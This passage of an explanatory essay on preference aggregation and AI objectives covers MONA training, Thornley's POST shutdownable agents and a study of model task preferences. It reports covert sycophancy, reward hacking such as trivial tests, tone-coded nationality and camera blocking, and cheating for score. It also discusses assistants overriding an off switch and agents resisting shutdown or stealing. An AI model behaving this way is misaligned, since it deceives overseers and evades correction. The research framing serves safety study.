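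External preferences can also be hostile. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, recalls Bernard Williams's example of a majority so prejudiced that merely knowing a small minority lives among them upsets them. Adding up everyone's satisfaction might favour removing the minority. In another example, by Amartya Sen, a poor man gains at a richer man's expense, either because the government redistributes some wealth or because it lets him torture the richer man for pleasure. If each man's level of satisfaction is the same under both policies, a theory based only on those levels must rank the two policies equally.

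The utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare replied that no actual Nazi had a strong enough desire to outweigh his victims' suffering. Chang answers that the desires need not be strong if enough people have them. If removal takes 1,000 points from each victim and gives each bigot a tenth of a point, the total gain exceeds the total loss once there are more than 10,000 bigots per victim.

The economist John Harsanyi, another utilitarian, wanted to leave out preferences that come from hostility, such as sadism and envy. Robert Goodin's 1986 essay *Laundering Preferences* discusses this kind of filtering. Chang notes Goodin's point that the reasons people want things are still information about their utility, which suggests that a utilitarian can consistently consider those reasons. But removing only hostile preferences leaves Carol's affection for Ben in the sum, so Y still wins. To stop the double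 counting, the council would also have to leave out preferences that come from affection.

The council could also give external preferences less weight without ignoring them. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, describe Mr A, who doesn't want to read a certain book but cares even more that Ms B not read it. They argue that his stronger desire need not matter more, because he has no right to decide what Ms B reads. Under this approach, X would win if the council gave Carol's concern for Ben less than two thirds of its full weight. But it is hard to see how the council could justify any particular fraction.

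### A choice that nobody wants

Ignoring external preferences means ignoring some of what people care about most. Many parents would put a child's recovery ahead of anything they want for themselves. *What is the general Welfare?*, a 2025 paper on equity, quotes the economists Ernst Fehr and Gary Charness, who say that if people are altruistic or dislike inequality, it makes little sense to design policies as if everyone cared only about their own consumption.

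Ignoring these preferences can lead to a choice that everyone affected rejects. Suppose a charity can give Grace and her grandson Theo a gain of 4 points each, or give Theo 7 and Grace nothing. Grace gives Theo's gains twice the weight of her own, so she prefers the second option by 14 to 12. Theo prefers it too, by 7 to 4. A charity that counted only their own gains would choose the first option, because its total is 8 points rather than 7.

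Economists call the rule against overriding a unanimous preference the *Pareto principle*. Chang thinks we can keep both this principle and people's rights if we let people give up their rights. Grace could insist on her 4 points, but if she would rather Theo had 7, the charity has no reason to force her share on her.

The council could instead count overall preferences but give less weight to people whom others care about. If it multiplies Ben's preference by 0.5, Y gets 1.5 points from him and 1.5 from Carol, and X wins by 4 to 3, as it does when we add up own gains. But Carol then has as much say as Ben over what happens to him. The method also fails if other people's concern for someone adds up to more than 1. To recover the sum of own gains for Grace and Theo, the charity would have to multiply Theo's preference by −1, and so count what he wants against him.

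### Leaving people in charge of their own lives

Carol may care about Ben but disagree with him about what is good for him. Suppose Ben enjoys gambling, and each of a million people would give up a thousandth of a point to stop him. Their preferences add up to 1,000 points, compared with perhaps 3 for Ben, even if his gambling affects nobody else.

*Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Mori, 2026) examines what follows if society has to let Ben decide. Under Mori's condition of *individual sovereignty*, when two options differ only in what happens to one person, society must rank them as that person does. The condition also covers risky options, so society must agree with Ben about every gamble over his own outcomes. This is possible only if society measures those outcomes by his own utility, multiplied by some positive number. The same goes for everyone else. Mori proves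 that society must then add up people's *self-regarding* utilities, which measure how much they value their own outcomes. Their concern for others can affect only how much weight each person gets in that sum.

The proof assumes that people don't care how their own outcomes are linked to other people's. That rules out a pupil who wants to go to whichever school her friends attend, and Mori accepts that the assumption may fail for school choice.

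Whoever sets the weights still has a lot of influence. To compare any two people's weights, Mori proposes taking the ratio each person assigns between them and using the geometric mean of those ratios. Suppose Ann gives Ben half the weight she gives herself, and Ben gives Ann half the weight he gives himself. Their ratios of Ben's weight to Ann's are 0.5 and 2, which cancel out. The method requires everyone to give everyone else some weight, so suppose Carol gives Ben 0.5 and Ann 0.1, a ratio of 5. The geometric mean is the cube root of 0.5 × 2 × 5, or about 1.71. Ben's 3 points then count as 5.1 against Ann's 4, and Y wins again. Carol's affection for Ben can therefore still determine who gets the money, although she can't overrule him about his own life.

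Mori gives up the Pareto principle to get this result. He contrasts his result with recent work by Maya Eden and Paolo Piacquadio, who keep the principle and find that people's concerns about others then determine almost everything. Neither result establishes which principle to keep, but together they show that it is hard to respect both what people want for others and their authority over themselves.

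### What someone wants and what is good for her

Mori also describes a wealthy person who supports higher taxes on the rich because she thinks they are fair. The taxes give her what she wants but leave her with less to spend. She is both an *agent*, someone with preferences about how the world should go, and a *patient*, someone whose life can go well or badly. A number beside her name could measure either how much she wants the taxes or how good they are for her.

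A helper that considers only what is good for a person may not be helping her on her own terms. Suppose she asks it to spend her savings on a well in a village she will never visit, and it books her a holiday instead. She might enjoy the holiday and still be furious. The helper also needs a theory of well-being to judge that the holiday is better for her. If no objective fact settles which theory is right, the helper is in effect substituting its own values for hers.

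Giving people whatever they want overall is also a problem, because people can want anything. If enough people in distant places wanted a stranger to suffer, a system that simply adds up preferences would have to hurt him, even though they would never find out whether he suffered. If its designers exclude cruel preferences, they are again relying on their own judgement of what is worth wanting.

The two approaches also include different beings. A newborn baby's life can go well or badly, but she has no views on matters such as taxes. A company pursues aims, but hardly anyone thinks it has a welfare apart from that of the people in it. A system that serves only agents' preferences will protect the baby only because adults care about her.

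### Three designs for an assistant

Suppose Carol has a powerful AI assistant, and she cares about Ben as before but not at all about Ann. The assistant's developers could design it to serve Carol's overall preferences, to weigh the interests of everyone affected, or to follow norms that people have agreed on for assistants. For simplicity, assume the agreed norm is to serve the user but never impose a loss on anyone without their consent. The table shows whether the assistant would take each action under each design if nobody has consented to a loss.

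| Possible action | Serves Carol | Weighs everyone's interests | Follows the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben gains 3 and Carol gains nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carol gains 1 and Ann loses 100 | Yes | No | No |
| Carol gains 100 and Ann loses 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Carol loses 10 and Ann gains 11 | No | Yes | No |

To serve Carol, the assistant has to know what she values for its own sake, what she believes will follow from each action, and how much she cares about other people. It might correct her factual mistakes, but more information wouldn't necessarily make her care about Ann. Gabriel (2020) also points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that people can be rational and well informed and still want to harm themselves or others. He adds that people with few opportunities may have learned to want very little, so an assistant that follows their preferences would give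 them little. Future generations would also depend on how much people now alive care about them, and Gabriel expects people to care less about more distant generations.

Much of the data that developers call human preferences doesn't show what anyone wants overall. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that people who compare a model's answers usually judge how well each one meets some standard, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. The paper also describes a hypothetical survey in which most users say they would enjoy a language model that could generate copyrighted stories. Their answers may be good evidence of what they would enjoy, but some may think, all things considered, that the model should respect writers' rights. A developer who treated the answers as overall preferences would miss this.

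An assistant that weighs everyone's interests has to know who is affected and how much each person gains or loses, on a scale that allows comparisons between people. Defenders of this approach often appeal to a theorem Harsanyi proved in 1955. The theorem is that if every person and the system itself maximise expected utility and share the same beliefs about what is likely, and the system prefers whatever everyone prefers, then the system must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities.

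If the utilities in the theorem represent overall preferences, the sum can count Ben twice. If they represent only each person's own gains, the system can override a unanimous preference, as the charity did with Grace and Theo. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say the theorem applies most intuitively to self-regarding preferences, but then "everyone prefers" has to mean that everyone gains, not that everyone wants the outcome. The theorem also doesn't determine what the weights should be. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because a fair judge would imagine having the same chance of being each person.

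There are practical obstacles too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a single AI system couldn't gather and process enough information to satisfy the preferences of all humanity. They also doubt that any developer would have an incentive to build such a system, and fear that it would give enormous power to whoever did. The last row of the table shows the incentive problem on a small scale, since Carol is unlikely to pay for an assistant that takes 10 points from her to give Ann 11.

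Gabriel's paper is an early argument for basing AI systems on agreed principles. He thinks the main task is to find principles that people who disagree about morality can still accept as fair, rather than to discover the true moral theory. Principles can also combine several aims, for example by letting an assistant follow its user's wishes unless that would harm someone else.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest different norms for different roles. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should act as a good assistant would. That includes learning what its user values, admitting when it doesn't know, leaving hard choices to her, and refusing to help her hurt people. They also suggest that writers might have a veto over the copying of their copyrighted stories, even if most users would enjoy the copies.

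An assistant of this kind needs to understand the norms well enough to apply them in new situations. It still has to learn what Carol wants, but it doesn't have to compare her gains with everybody else's. However, it can miss good opportunities. In the third row of the table, it passes up 100 points for Carol because Ann would lose 1. If it could ask Ann, she would probably agree in return for 2 points, but such a deal isn't possible when an action affects thousands of strangers.

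People may also fail to agree on norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that a system could follow norms people *would* agree to, and that people who disagree can use separate systems when those systems have little effect on anyone else. They hope everyone can at least agree on minimum safety standards for systems that seriously affect others. They think this would be easier than agreeing on how to compare everyone's preferences, and they are probably right.

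But predicting what people would agree to brings back the question of which preferences to count. If Ann, Ben and Carol voted on the two projects, Y would win two to one, and Carol's mild concern for Ben would count as much as Ann's 4 points. A prejudiced majority could vote for norms that burden a minority. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore favour norms that nobody affected could reasonably reject. That would protect Ann from an unfair norm, but someone would still have to decide which objections are reasonable and speak for babies, animals and people not yet born.

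### Twenty models choosing their own work

All three designs have the assistant serve other people's preferences, but it may also have its own, at least in the sense that it consistently chooses some options over others. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) looked for such patterns in 20 language models from ten providers, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken.

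Many earlier studies only asked models what they would prefer. Wang and colleagues made each model choose between two tasks and then start on the one it had chosen. They ran three experiments:

- In the first, a model chose between a list of items and another list twice as long. Some of the work was tedious, such as converting temperatures or putting words in alphabetical order, and some was creative, such as inventing metaphors or crossword clues.
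- In the second, it chose which of two questions to answer. Of the 200 questions, 180 came from the website Quora. The other 20 were "leisure" questions, which the researchers produced by letting models write about anything they liked and then working out what question might have prompted each piece.
- In the third, it chose between two professional tasks from different sectors of the economy. The researchers stopped the work early to save money, but the models didn't know this would happen.

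The models chose the shorter list more often for tedious work than for creative work of similar length, and the gap was larger in more capable models. Nearly all the models favoured the leisure questions, which tended to invite abstract reflection, over every type of question that people had asked. Requests for ethical judgements and product recommendations ranked near the bottom. Among the professional tasks, the models favoured scientific and technical work but not real estate.

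Wang and colleagues also estimated that, other things equal, models would choose a question about 76% of the time if it left a lot of room for a helpful answer, but only about 14% of the time if the asker might not welcome the honest answer. The researchers call the second pattern *covert sycophancy*, because the model avoids the question instead of flattering the asker.

More capable models also had more consistent preferences about questions, with fewer circular choices. The evidence was weaker for professional tasks, where the link between capability and consistency was no longer statistically significant after excluding models that strongly tended to pick whichever task came first, or whichever came second.

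These results are good evidence that the models have stable tendencies to choose some tasks over others, but they don't show whether a model favours a task for itself or for its expected consequences. A model might avoid a long sorting task because sorting is tedious, or because a longer list leaves more room for mistakes. It might avoid telling an unwelcome truth because of something about writing the answer, or because it expects the answer to upset someone. The estimates for helpfulness and harm show that models respond to features connected with consequences, but the experiments never changed the consequences while keeping the task the same.

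Researchers could do this the way Alice's assistant did when it offered her healthier ice cream. They could give a model the same two questions several times, sometimes telling it that the asker will read the answer and sometimes that nobody will. If the model stopped avoiding unwelcome truths when told nobody would read its answer, it had probably been avoiding the asker's reaction. The researchers would also have to check that the model believed what they told it about who would read the answer. Yamin and colleagues took a step toward this by measuring models' beliefs about a diagnosis separately from their decisions.

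### Whether those preferences should count

Wang and colleagues use "preference" to describe behavior and take no position on whether a model has experiences or moral status. Whether its preferences should count depends partly on what we think makes preferences matter. If reliably steering towards certain outcomes is enough, a chess program's preference for winning would count, and perhaps a thermostat's preference for 20 degrees. If only beings whose lives can go well or badly count, we would need evidence that the model is a moral patient as well as an agent. Its choices between tasks don't provide that evidence, however consistent they are.

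Copying models would make a simple sum of preferences hard to defend. Suppose a company runs a million copies of a model that wishes to avoid sorting a list, and we give each copy's wish a weight of 0.001. Together the copies count for 1,000 points, far more than Ann's 4. Anyone who could afford more computers could then get the outcome they prefer by running more copies.

Developers may have practical reasons to satisfy a model's preferences even if those preferences have no moral weight. If an AI system wants something its developers didn't intend, it may try to get it by deceiving them or escaping their control. One proposal is for developers to give the system what it wants when that takes few resources, provided they don't catch it behaving dangerously and satisfying the preference doesn't make it much less useful. A system that can get what it wants honestly has less to gain from cheating,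 just as people who can buy food have less reason to steal it.

Suppose a model cares only about getting a high score on each task, with a maximum of 1. It expects 0.6 for honest work. It thinks cheating has a 70% chance of getting the full score and a 30% chance of being caught and getting 0. Cheating therefore has an expected score of 0.7, so the model cheats. Now suppose the developers promise it 0.95 on every task unless they catch it misbehaving. If the model is 90% sure they will keep their word, and treats a broken promise as a score of 0, honest work has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, so it works honestly. If it is only 70% sure, honest work has an expected score of 0.665 and it still cheats. Developers therefore have to keep these promises consistently, including during tests.

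The proposal might also improve work that humans can't easily check, such as research on AI safety, because a model with less to gain from a high score has less reason to make poor work look good. But the model might also put in less effort. Developers could reserve a small bonus for good work, such as the remaining 0.05, and test whether that was enough to maintain effort.

A more serious danger is that the model also has an ambition that developers can't easily satisfy, such as gaining long-term power. If developers satisfy its wish for high scores, that ambition could have more influence over its behavior. Even a model without such an ambition might overestimate its chances of misbehaving without being caught. And if a future system were almost certain that it could take control, a guaranteed score of 0.95 might not be enough to stop it from trying.

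Developers also need to know whether the model wants the score as an end or as a means. If it wants the score for its own sake, they can easily supply one. If it wants a high score so that they will release it or let it shape later models, a score without those effects won't satisfy it. They could test this by offering a choice between a score of 1 that has no effect on any model and a score of 0.8 that helps determine how they train the next one. A model that wanted only the score would take the 1. Taking the 0.8 would show an interest in the score's effects, which would be much harder to satisfy and perhaps unsafe. Taking the 1 would be less conclusive, because a model with long-term ambitions might do so to hide them.

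## Which time horizon an agent's objectives should cover

Developers of assistants that serve people have to decide how far into the future outcomes should count. This *horizon* can change what an assistant does. A model whose only objective is a high score on its current task is easier to satisfy than one with plans for the next ten years.

Suppose Priya's assistant can spend this week on one of two jobs for her online shop. Filling a rush order earns 3 points this week and nothing later. Rebuilding the website loses 1 point this week in missed sales but earns 1 point in each of the next ten weeks.

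| Weeks counted | Rush order | New website |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 11 | 3 | 9 |

The assistant fills the rush order if it counts up to four weeks, is indifferent at five, and rebuilds the website if it counts six or more.

The agent can also reach the long-run answer while counting only this week, if someone else estimates the later benefits. Suppose Priya adds her estimate of each job's later benefits to its score for the week, as in the bootstrapped return. The rush order then scores 3 + 0 = 3, and the website scores −1 + 10 = 9.

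The choice then depends on Priya's judgement. If she thinks the new website will help for only three weeks, it scores −1 + 3 = 2 and the assistant fills the rush order. But her estimate doesn't have to be very accurate, since the assistant will choose the website whenever it is above 4 points.

This arrangement also avoids the problem the delivery robot had when its reward was V. A robot that considers only the next minute will deliver, because delivering earns 99 points and staying on the hill earns 97. It doesn't plan to collect the 97 points repeatedly.

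### Doing what the user would want done next

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a similar design in Arbital's *Act based agents*. An *act-based agent* chooses each action by what its user would want it to do next. It might do what she would approve of, do what she would do herself, or serve her current goals. An act-based agent rebuilds Priya's website because she wants that done this week, even though she wants it for the sake of the ten weeks that follow.

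Christiano argues that this design can tolerate mistakes. An agent needs only a very vague understanding of people to guess that its user wouldn't approve of being killed. Even if it misunderstands her in smaller ways, it will probably still ask her what to do and avoid manipulating her, which gives her a chance to correct it.

Christiano reports in a comment on Arbital that Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, is less optimistic. A program that learns to predict people's approval might infer that they approve of whatever maximises some quantity, but get the quantity wrong. It might then predict that they would approve of an action that kills them. Christiano's argument therefore works only if the program applies its vague understanding of people even to actions unlike any it has seen them judge.

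The main drawback of the design is that the agent has only as much foresight as its user. Christiano thinks the user can keep up even if she is slower than the agent. She could take a few days to evaluate a decision the agent made in seconds, get help from other AI systems, or delegate the evaluation to people she trusts. He intends the design as a temporary solution and expects it to last, at most, until society is perhaps ten or a hundred times as capable as it is today.

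### What "short-term" can mean

Christiano's act-based agents serve what he calls *short-term preferences-on-reflection*, meaning what a person would want to happen next if she had a long time to think about it. These preferences are short-term because they concern what happens next, however long she would spend thinking about them.

The chess program AlphaZero illustrates the difference. Its long-term goal is to win. A neural network suggests a next move almost immediately, then the program explores many possible continuations and may choose a different move. The suggestion and the final choice both concern only the next move, but the final choice is based on more computation. With unlimited computation, the program would rank moves by their true chances of leading to a win, so its choice of a single move would take the whole game into account.

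Someone's short-term preference is different from what they would enjoy most right now, though the two are easy to confuse. An assistant that served Alice's immediate enjoyment would bring her ice cream, while one that served her present ranking of tonight's dinners would bring vegetables. If reflection would show her that vegetables do nothing for her health, an assistant that served her preference on reflection would also bring ice cream.

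People have used "short" and "long" for at least six differences:

| What differs | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| When the outcomes happen | This week | The next ten years |
| What the agent evaluates | Its next action | Any plan that might achieve a goal |
| How much the person has thought | Her present answer | Her answer after long reflection |
| How far the agent searches | A few obvious options | Many options and their distant consequences |
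| What the agent aims at | Whatever she wants | The particular things she wants |
| How she checks an action | She understands the reasons for it | She follows a procedure for scoring it, perhaps with AI help |

An agent's time horizon can be short in one row and long in another. Giving an assistant a more powerful search, for example, makes it better at achieving its aim without changing the aim. The rows about timing and actions are closely connected, because people usually rank what could happen this week partly by what it will lead to later.

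Relying on reflection creates a further problem, because what Priya wants now may differ from what she would want after thinking. Suppose she presses her assistant's off switch, but the assistant predicts that after a month's thought she would want it to keep running. If it acts on that prediction, it ignores the switch. The prediction could be wrong, or based on a kind of reflection that Priya would reject. Developers could require the assistant to obey the switch whatever it predicts. Priya would then stay in control, though the assistant would sometimes shut down when she later wished it hadn't.

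### Narrow and ambitious value learning

Developers also have to decide which of Priya's goals the assistant should learn. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, also by Christiano, describes two extremes.

With *ambitious value learning*, the assistant learns what Priya wants in the very long run, well enough to keep pursuing it if she died tomorrow. It might spend years on projects she would never have considered. With *narrow value learning*, it learns that she wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or wants to fix a bug without causing new ones. It may correct what she would recognise as mistakes, but it doesn't replace her short-term goals with very different ones.

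Most of these narrow goals are means to something else. Priya doesn't want an appointment for its own sake, for example. The assistant can pursue these goals without knowing what they are for, as long as she has chosen them well.

*What is narrow value learning?* uses the term slightly differently, defining narrow value learning as producing the behavior people want in a limited domain, without expecting that behavior to carry over to new circumstances. By this definition, an assistant that manages pensions could be narrow even though it plans forty years ahead.

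Christiano sees the appeal of the ambitious approach but thinks it would be very hard. People give inconsistent answers to simple questions, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's. The assistant would also need answers to questions outside anyone's experience, including which new kinds of creatures to care about. He says it is unclear how to solve this problem even with unlimited computing power.

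An obvious objection to the narrow approach is that a sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than people can, and we would eventually want to use them. Christiano gives three reasons to think the narrow approach could still take us a long way:

- People have clear instrumental goals, such as gaining resources, understanding the world and staying in control of their AI systems. An assistant could pursue these with all its ingenuity and leave the resources under human control.
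- An assistant could help people avoid mistakes when they think about what they ultimately want, without knowing the answer in advance.
- People who work with AI assistants could make and carry out very sophisticated plans themselves.

The first reason depends on the assistant understanding what "control" means. If it misunderstood subtly, Priya might not notice, because she could feel in control when she wasn't. If it treated gaining resources as an end in itself, it might keep gaining them long after she had any use for them.

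### Training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a training method that works much like Priya's arrangement. They called it MONA, short for "myopic (short-sighted) optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for rewards that come later. With MONA, it gets credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be in the future.

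The aim is to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward through a series of steps that its designers wouldn't want. At least two of the steps must be necessary for the reward. An overseer may miss this because each step can look harmless.

In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It received reward for writing correct tests and for passing them, but not for making the tests thorough. With ordinary training, it learned to write easy tests, such as tests that all had the same right answer, so a program could pass by always giving that answer. It got high rewards, but its programs did badly on better, held-back tests. With MONA, the model got less reward in training but did better on the held-back tests, even though both methods used the same rewards for each step.

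In another experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to accept or reject them. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with more suspicion. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its decisions became much less accurate. The model trained with MONA didn't use nationality and did about as well as possible without it.

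A third experiment varied the horizon directly. An agent on a grid earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. For example, an agent that pushes in one box in 5 steps scores 0.95, while one that blocks the camera and pushes in both in 20 steps scores 1.80. Agents with long horizons learned to block the camera, while agents trained with MONA pushed in one box.

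Farquhar and colleagues then added random errors to the overseer's judgements. With these errors, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even when the errors were large, the researchers could find a horizon long enough for the task but too short for the agent to block the camera.

MONA works because the agent has no incentive at any step to influence later states or rewards, a property Farquhar and colleagues prove formally. The agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's judgement of the current step, for instance by making an action sound better than it is.

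The overseer also has to judge an action by the results she expects, without waiting to see the actual results. In a variation on the loan experiment, the researchers rated each rewritten application by giving it to a fixed copy of the model and checking whether the copy made the right decision. The model learned to signal nationality to the copy, and the hacking returned.

MONA can't prevent hacks that take only one step, such as writing a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. It removes a reason for a model to plan long-term hacks, but the model might still plan them for some other reason. It also discourages good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. When the Go program AlphaGo played "Move 37" against Lee Sedol, top players at first thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would probably have discouraged it. For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues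 did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

The camera experiment used perfect approval, with or without added errors. Real overseers would often be trained models, so Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried approval from models that had learned to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behavior or to hacking.

| | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the task as intended |
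|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the original researchers released. The agent in the last row never hacked, but it also rarely did anything useful. It had trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Its lack of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that has hardly learned anything won't have learned to hack. With longer training, the agent might become more useful, or it might start hacking.

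### Feedback with hindsight

MONA relies on a forecast, which can be wrong. If an assistant persuades Alice that vegetables will improve her health, she may rate its advice highly that evening and learn only later that it was useless. Training on her immediate ratings would reward the assistant for being persuasive.

*RLHS* (2025) proposes *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, which aims to correct ratings given before people know how an answer turns out. People see a simulation of what happens later, then rate the answer. In simulations of three consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, training with hindsight left users better off than training on immediate feedback, and users remained highly satisfied. The paper notes that a simple simulation may not be enough for decisions whose effects unfold over many stages.

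Farquhar and colleagues think foresight will be safer for systems more capable than people. Once feedback depends on outcomes, an agent can gain by influencing how the outcomes look, as the model did when it signalled nationality to its copy. They would rather use foresight and deal with misleading single answers in other ways.

The choice between hindsight and foresight depends on whether bad forecasts or tampered measurements are more likely. Hindsight is useful when people forecast badly and the agent can't affect how anyone measures the result, but foresight is safer when the agent can tamper with the measurement. A simulated future rules out tampering with the real world, but an agent might still learn to give advice whose harms the simulator leaves out.

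### When a person's own horizons disagree

So far, Priya's view of how much the future matters has stayed the same, but many people's views change as a reward gets closer. Researchers often model this with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward r that arrives after t days is worth r/(1 + kt) now. People with a higher k are less patient.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical k for people of about 0.013. Suppose Nadia has this k and can receive £60 on 1 June or £100 sixty days later. Sixty days before 1 June, the £60 is worth £33.70 to her and the £100 is worth £39.10, so she plans to wait. On 1 June, the £100 is worth only £56.20 to her, so she takes the £60.

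Someone with a constant discount factor would never switch like this, because each day of delay would reduce a reward's value by the same proportion no matter when she chose. Nadia's switch is an example of *present bias*. If only the date has changed, her assistant has some reason to follow her earlier plan. But if her boiler has broken since then, she has a new reason to want the money now, and the assistant should act on her new preference.

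*Humans are not agents* describes a harder conflict. A person doesn't want to live beyond a hundred, but every year she wants to live until the next. An assistant that always follows her yearly preference will try to keep her alive forever, while one that follows her preference about her whole life will eventually have to act against what she wants that year. The global theory that Parfit defended with the case of the addict would favour her preference about her whole life, but that preference may be no better informed than the yearly one.

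The assistant could ask which preference she wants to prevail. Suppose she has no settled view, and the assistant has to schedule a meeting for her with one of two philosophers. One would permanently convince her to follow her long-term preference, and the other her short-term preference. The assistant therefore can't serve what she wants without influencing it. She would approve of the result either way, so the assistant can't use her later approval to decide which meeting to arrange.

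Companies that recommend videos or articles face this problem on a much larger scale. Suppose a video app tries to maximise the time Leo spends watching. If it shows him the calm videos he likes now, he will watch 15 hours a month. If it shows him sensational ones, he will watch only 10 hours in the first month, but he will develop a taste for them and watch 45 hours every month after that.

| Horizon | Calm videos | Sensational videos |
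|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 15 hours | 10 hours |
| 12 months | 180 hours | 505 hours |

An app with a one-month horizon shows Leo the calm videos, while one with a one-year horizon changes his tastes. The longer horizon makes the app worse for him by his present standards, because the app is maximising the wrong thing. By his later standards he may be content, much as Arneson would be after taking the pill.

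A short horizon removes the app's incentive to change Leo, though it could still change him by accident. Another approach scores each recommendation by how much he would like it given his tastes before he used the app. Farquhar and colleagues describe an earlier content recommender example, from Tom Everitt and others, as a special case of MONA with the environment's own reward removed.

However, scoring everything by Leo's old tastes would also stop the app from introducing him to jazz, which he might be glad to discover. The company could let him approve some changes in advance, for instance by asking whether he wants to broaden his taste in music, but his answer may depend on how the company asks.

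### Long-term plans without a reason to survive

A short horizon makes an agent depend on other people's foresight. If they can't see the value of an investment, the agent won't make it. A long horizon avoids this, but gives an agent more reason to resist shutdown, gain resources and influence how people judge it, whatever its goal.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories*, or POST. The aim is to remove agents' reason to resist shutdown while keeping their ability to plan far ahead. A trajectory is everything an agent does until it is shut down. The agent can prefer one ten-step trajectory to another, but it has no preference between a ten-step trajectory and a twenty-step one, however much better one of them is.

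Thornley uses "no preference" to mean that the agent chooses between the two at random, which is different from ranking them equally. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always prefer mint with chips to plain mint. If she had ranked pistachio and mint equally, she would have preferred mint with chips to pistachio.

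To see how this affects shutdown, Thornley imagines a badly trained agent that cares only about making paperclips. It can allow people to shut it down, or spend one paperclip's worth of resources on resisting:

| | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

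An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent ignores how likely each trajectory length is and compares the options one length at a time. At each length, allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip than resisting, so it allows shutdown.

Thornley compares this to an ice cream shop that chooses customers' flavours by spinning a wheel. If you have no preference between the flavours, you won't bribe the seller to make one of them more likely. Similarly, an agent with no preference between shorter and longer trajectories won't give anything up to make a longer one more likely. He proves that this follows from POST and some further conditions that he expects competent agents to satisfy.

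The agent can still invest. Suppose it can earn its user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. Taking the $1 earns the same amount whether people shut the agent down early or late, while investing earns nothing if they shut it down early and $3 if they shut it down late. Under further conditions, and if a dollar matters equally whether shutdown comes early or late, the agent adds the results for the two cases and chooses the investment, which totals $3 rather than $2. Thornley says the agent behaves as you might if you were certain that nothing you did could affect when you would die.

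That comparison also suggests a problem, because someone with this belief might be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and it will earn another $100 if it is still running later. It has a 99% chance of still running if it works honestly and a 1% chance if it steals. On average, honest work earns the user about $100 and theft earns about $3. But stealing earns $1 more whether or not the agent is still running later, so the agent steals.

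Thornley replies that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to care about obeying the law as well as making money. This works for mistakes that people notice and can repair, but it is less reassuring if one reckless action could do permanent damage.

An agent might also resist if surviving would be evidence about its own abilities. Suppose it thinks that resisting and surviving would show it was powerful enough to make 10 paperclips instead of 3. Resisting would then look better for the longer length, and the agent might choose it. Thornley answers that surviving after very little resistance would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put almost no effort into resisting and would almost certainly fail.

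His agents can also have reason to make arrangements in advance. In one example, an agent will be able to earn $3 more at the end if a coin lands tails, but not if it lands heads. The agent can make more of its long trajectories profitable by building a robot that will delay the agent's shutdown after tails. It has reason to do this because it cares how good its long trajectories are on average, even though it ignores how likely they are.

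| | Average if shut down early | Average if shut down late |
|---|---|---|
| Don't build the robot | $2 | $2.50 |
| Build the robot | $2 | $3.33 |

Thornley expects the cost of such arrangements to discourage agents from making them. In this example, the robot would have to cost more than about 42 cents to discourage an agent that gives each length equal weight. He also points out that the agent has to commit before it learns how the coin landed. Afterwards, it would again lose something at each length by resisting shutdown.

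The proposal allows an agent almost any preferences between trajectories of the same length, but it can't allow an intrinsic preference for resisting shutdown. An agent that valued resistance for its own sake would gain by resisting at every trajectory length. So developers still have to make sure that the agent doesn't come to value resistance in this way.

Thornley had already set out the idea in *The shutdown problem*. To train agents this way, developers give them less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length and prevent them from remembering which lengths they chose before. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* develops this training method, and Thornley reports that it worked well on simple reinforcement learning agents. Those agents had far fewer ways to resist than a language model with internet access would have.

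### How far ahead a language model looks

Developers who want an agent to have a particular time horizon also need to know what horizon it already has. Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for one in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small language model from 2025, by studying its choices and its internal workings.

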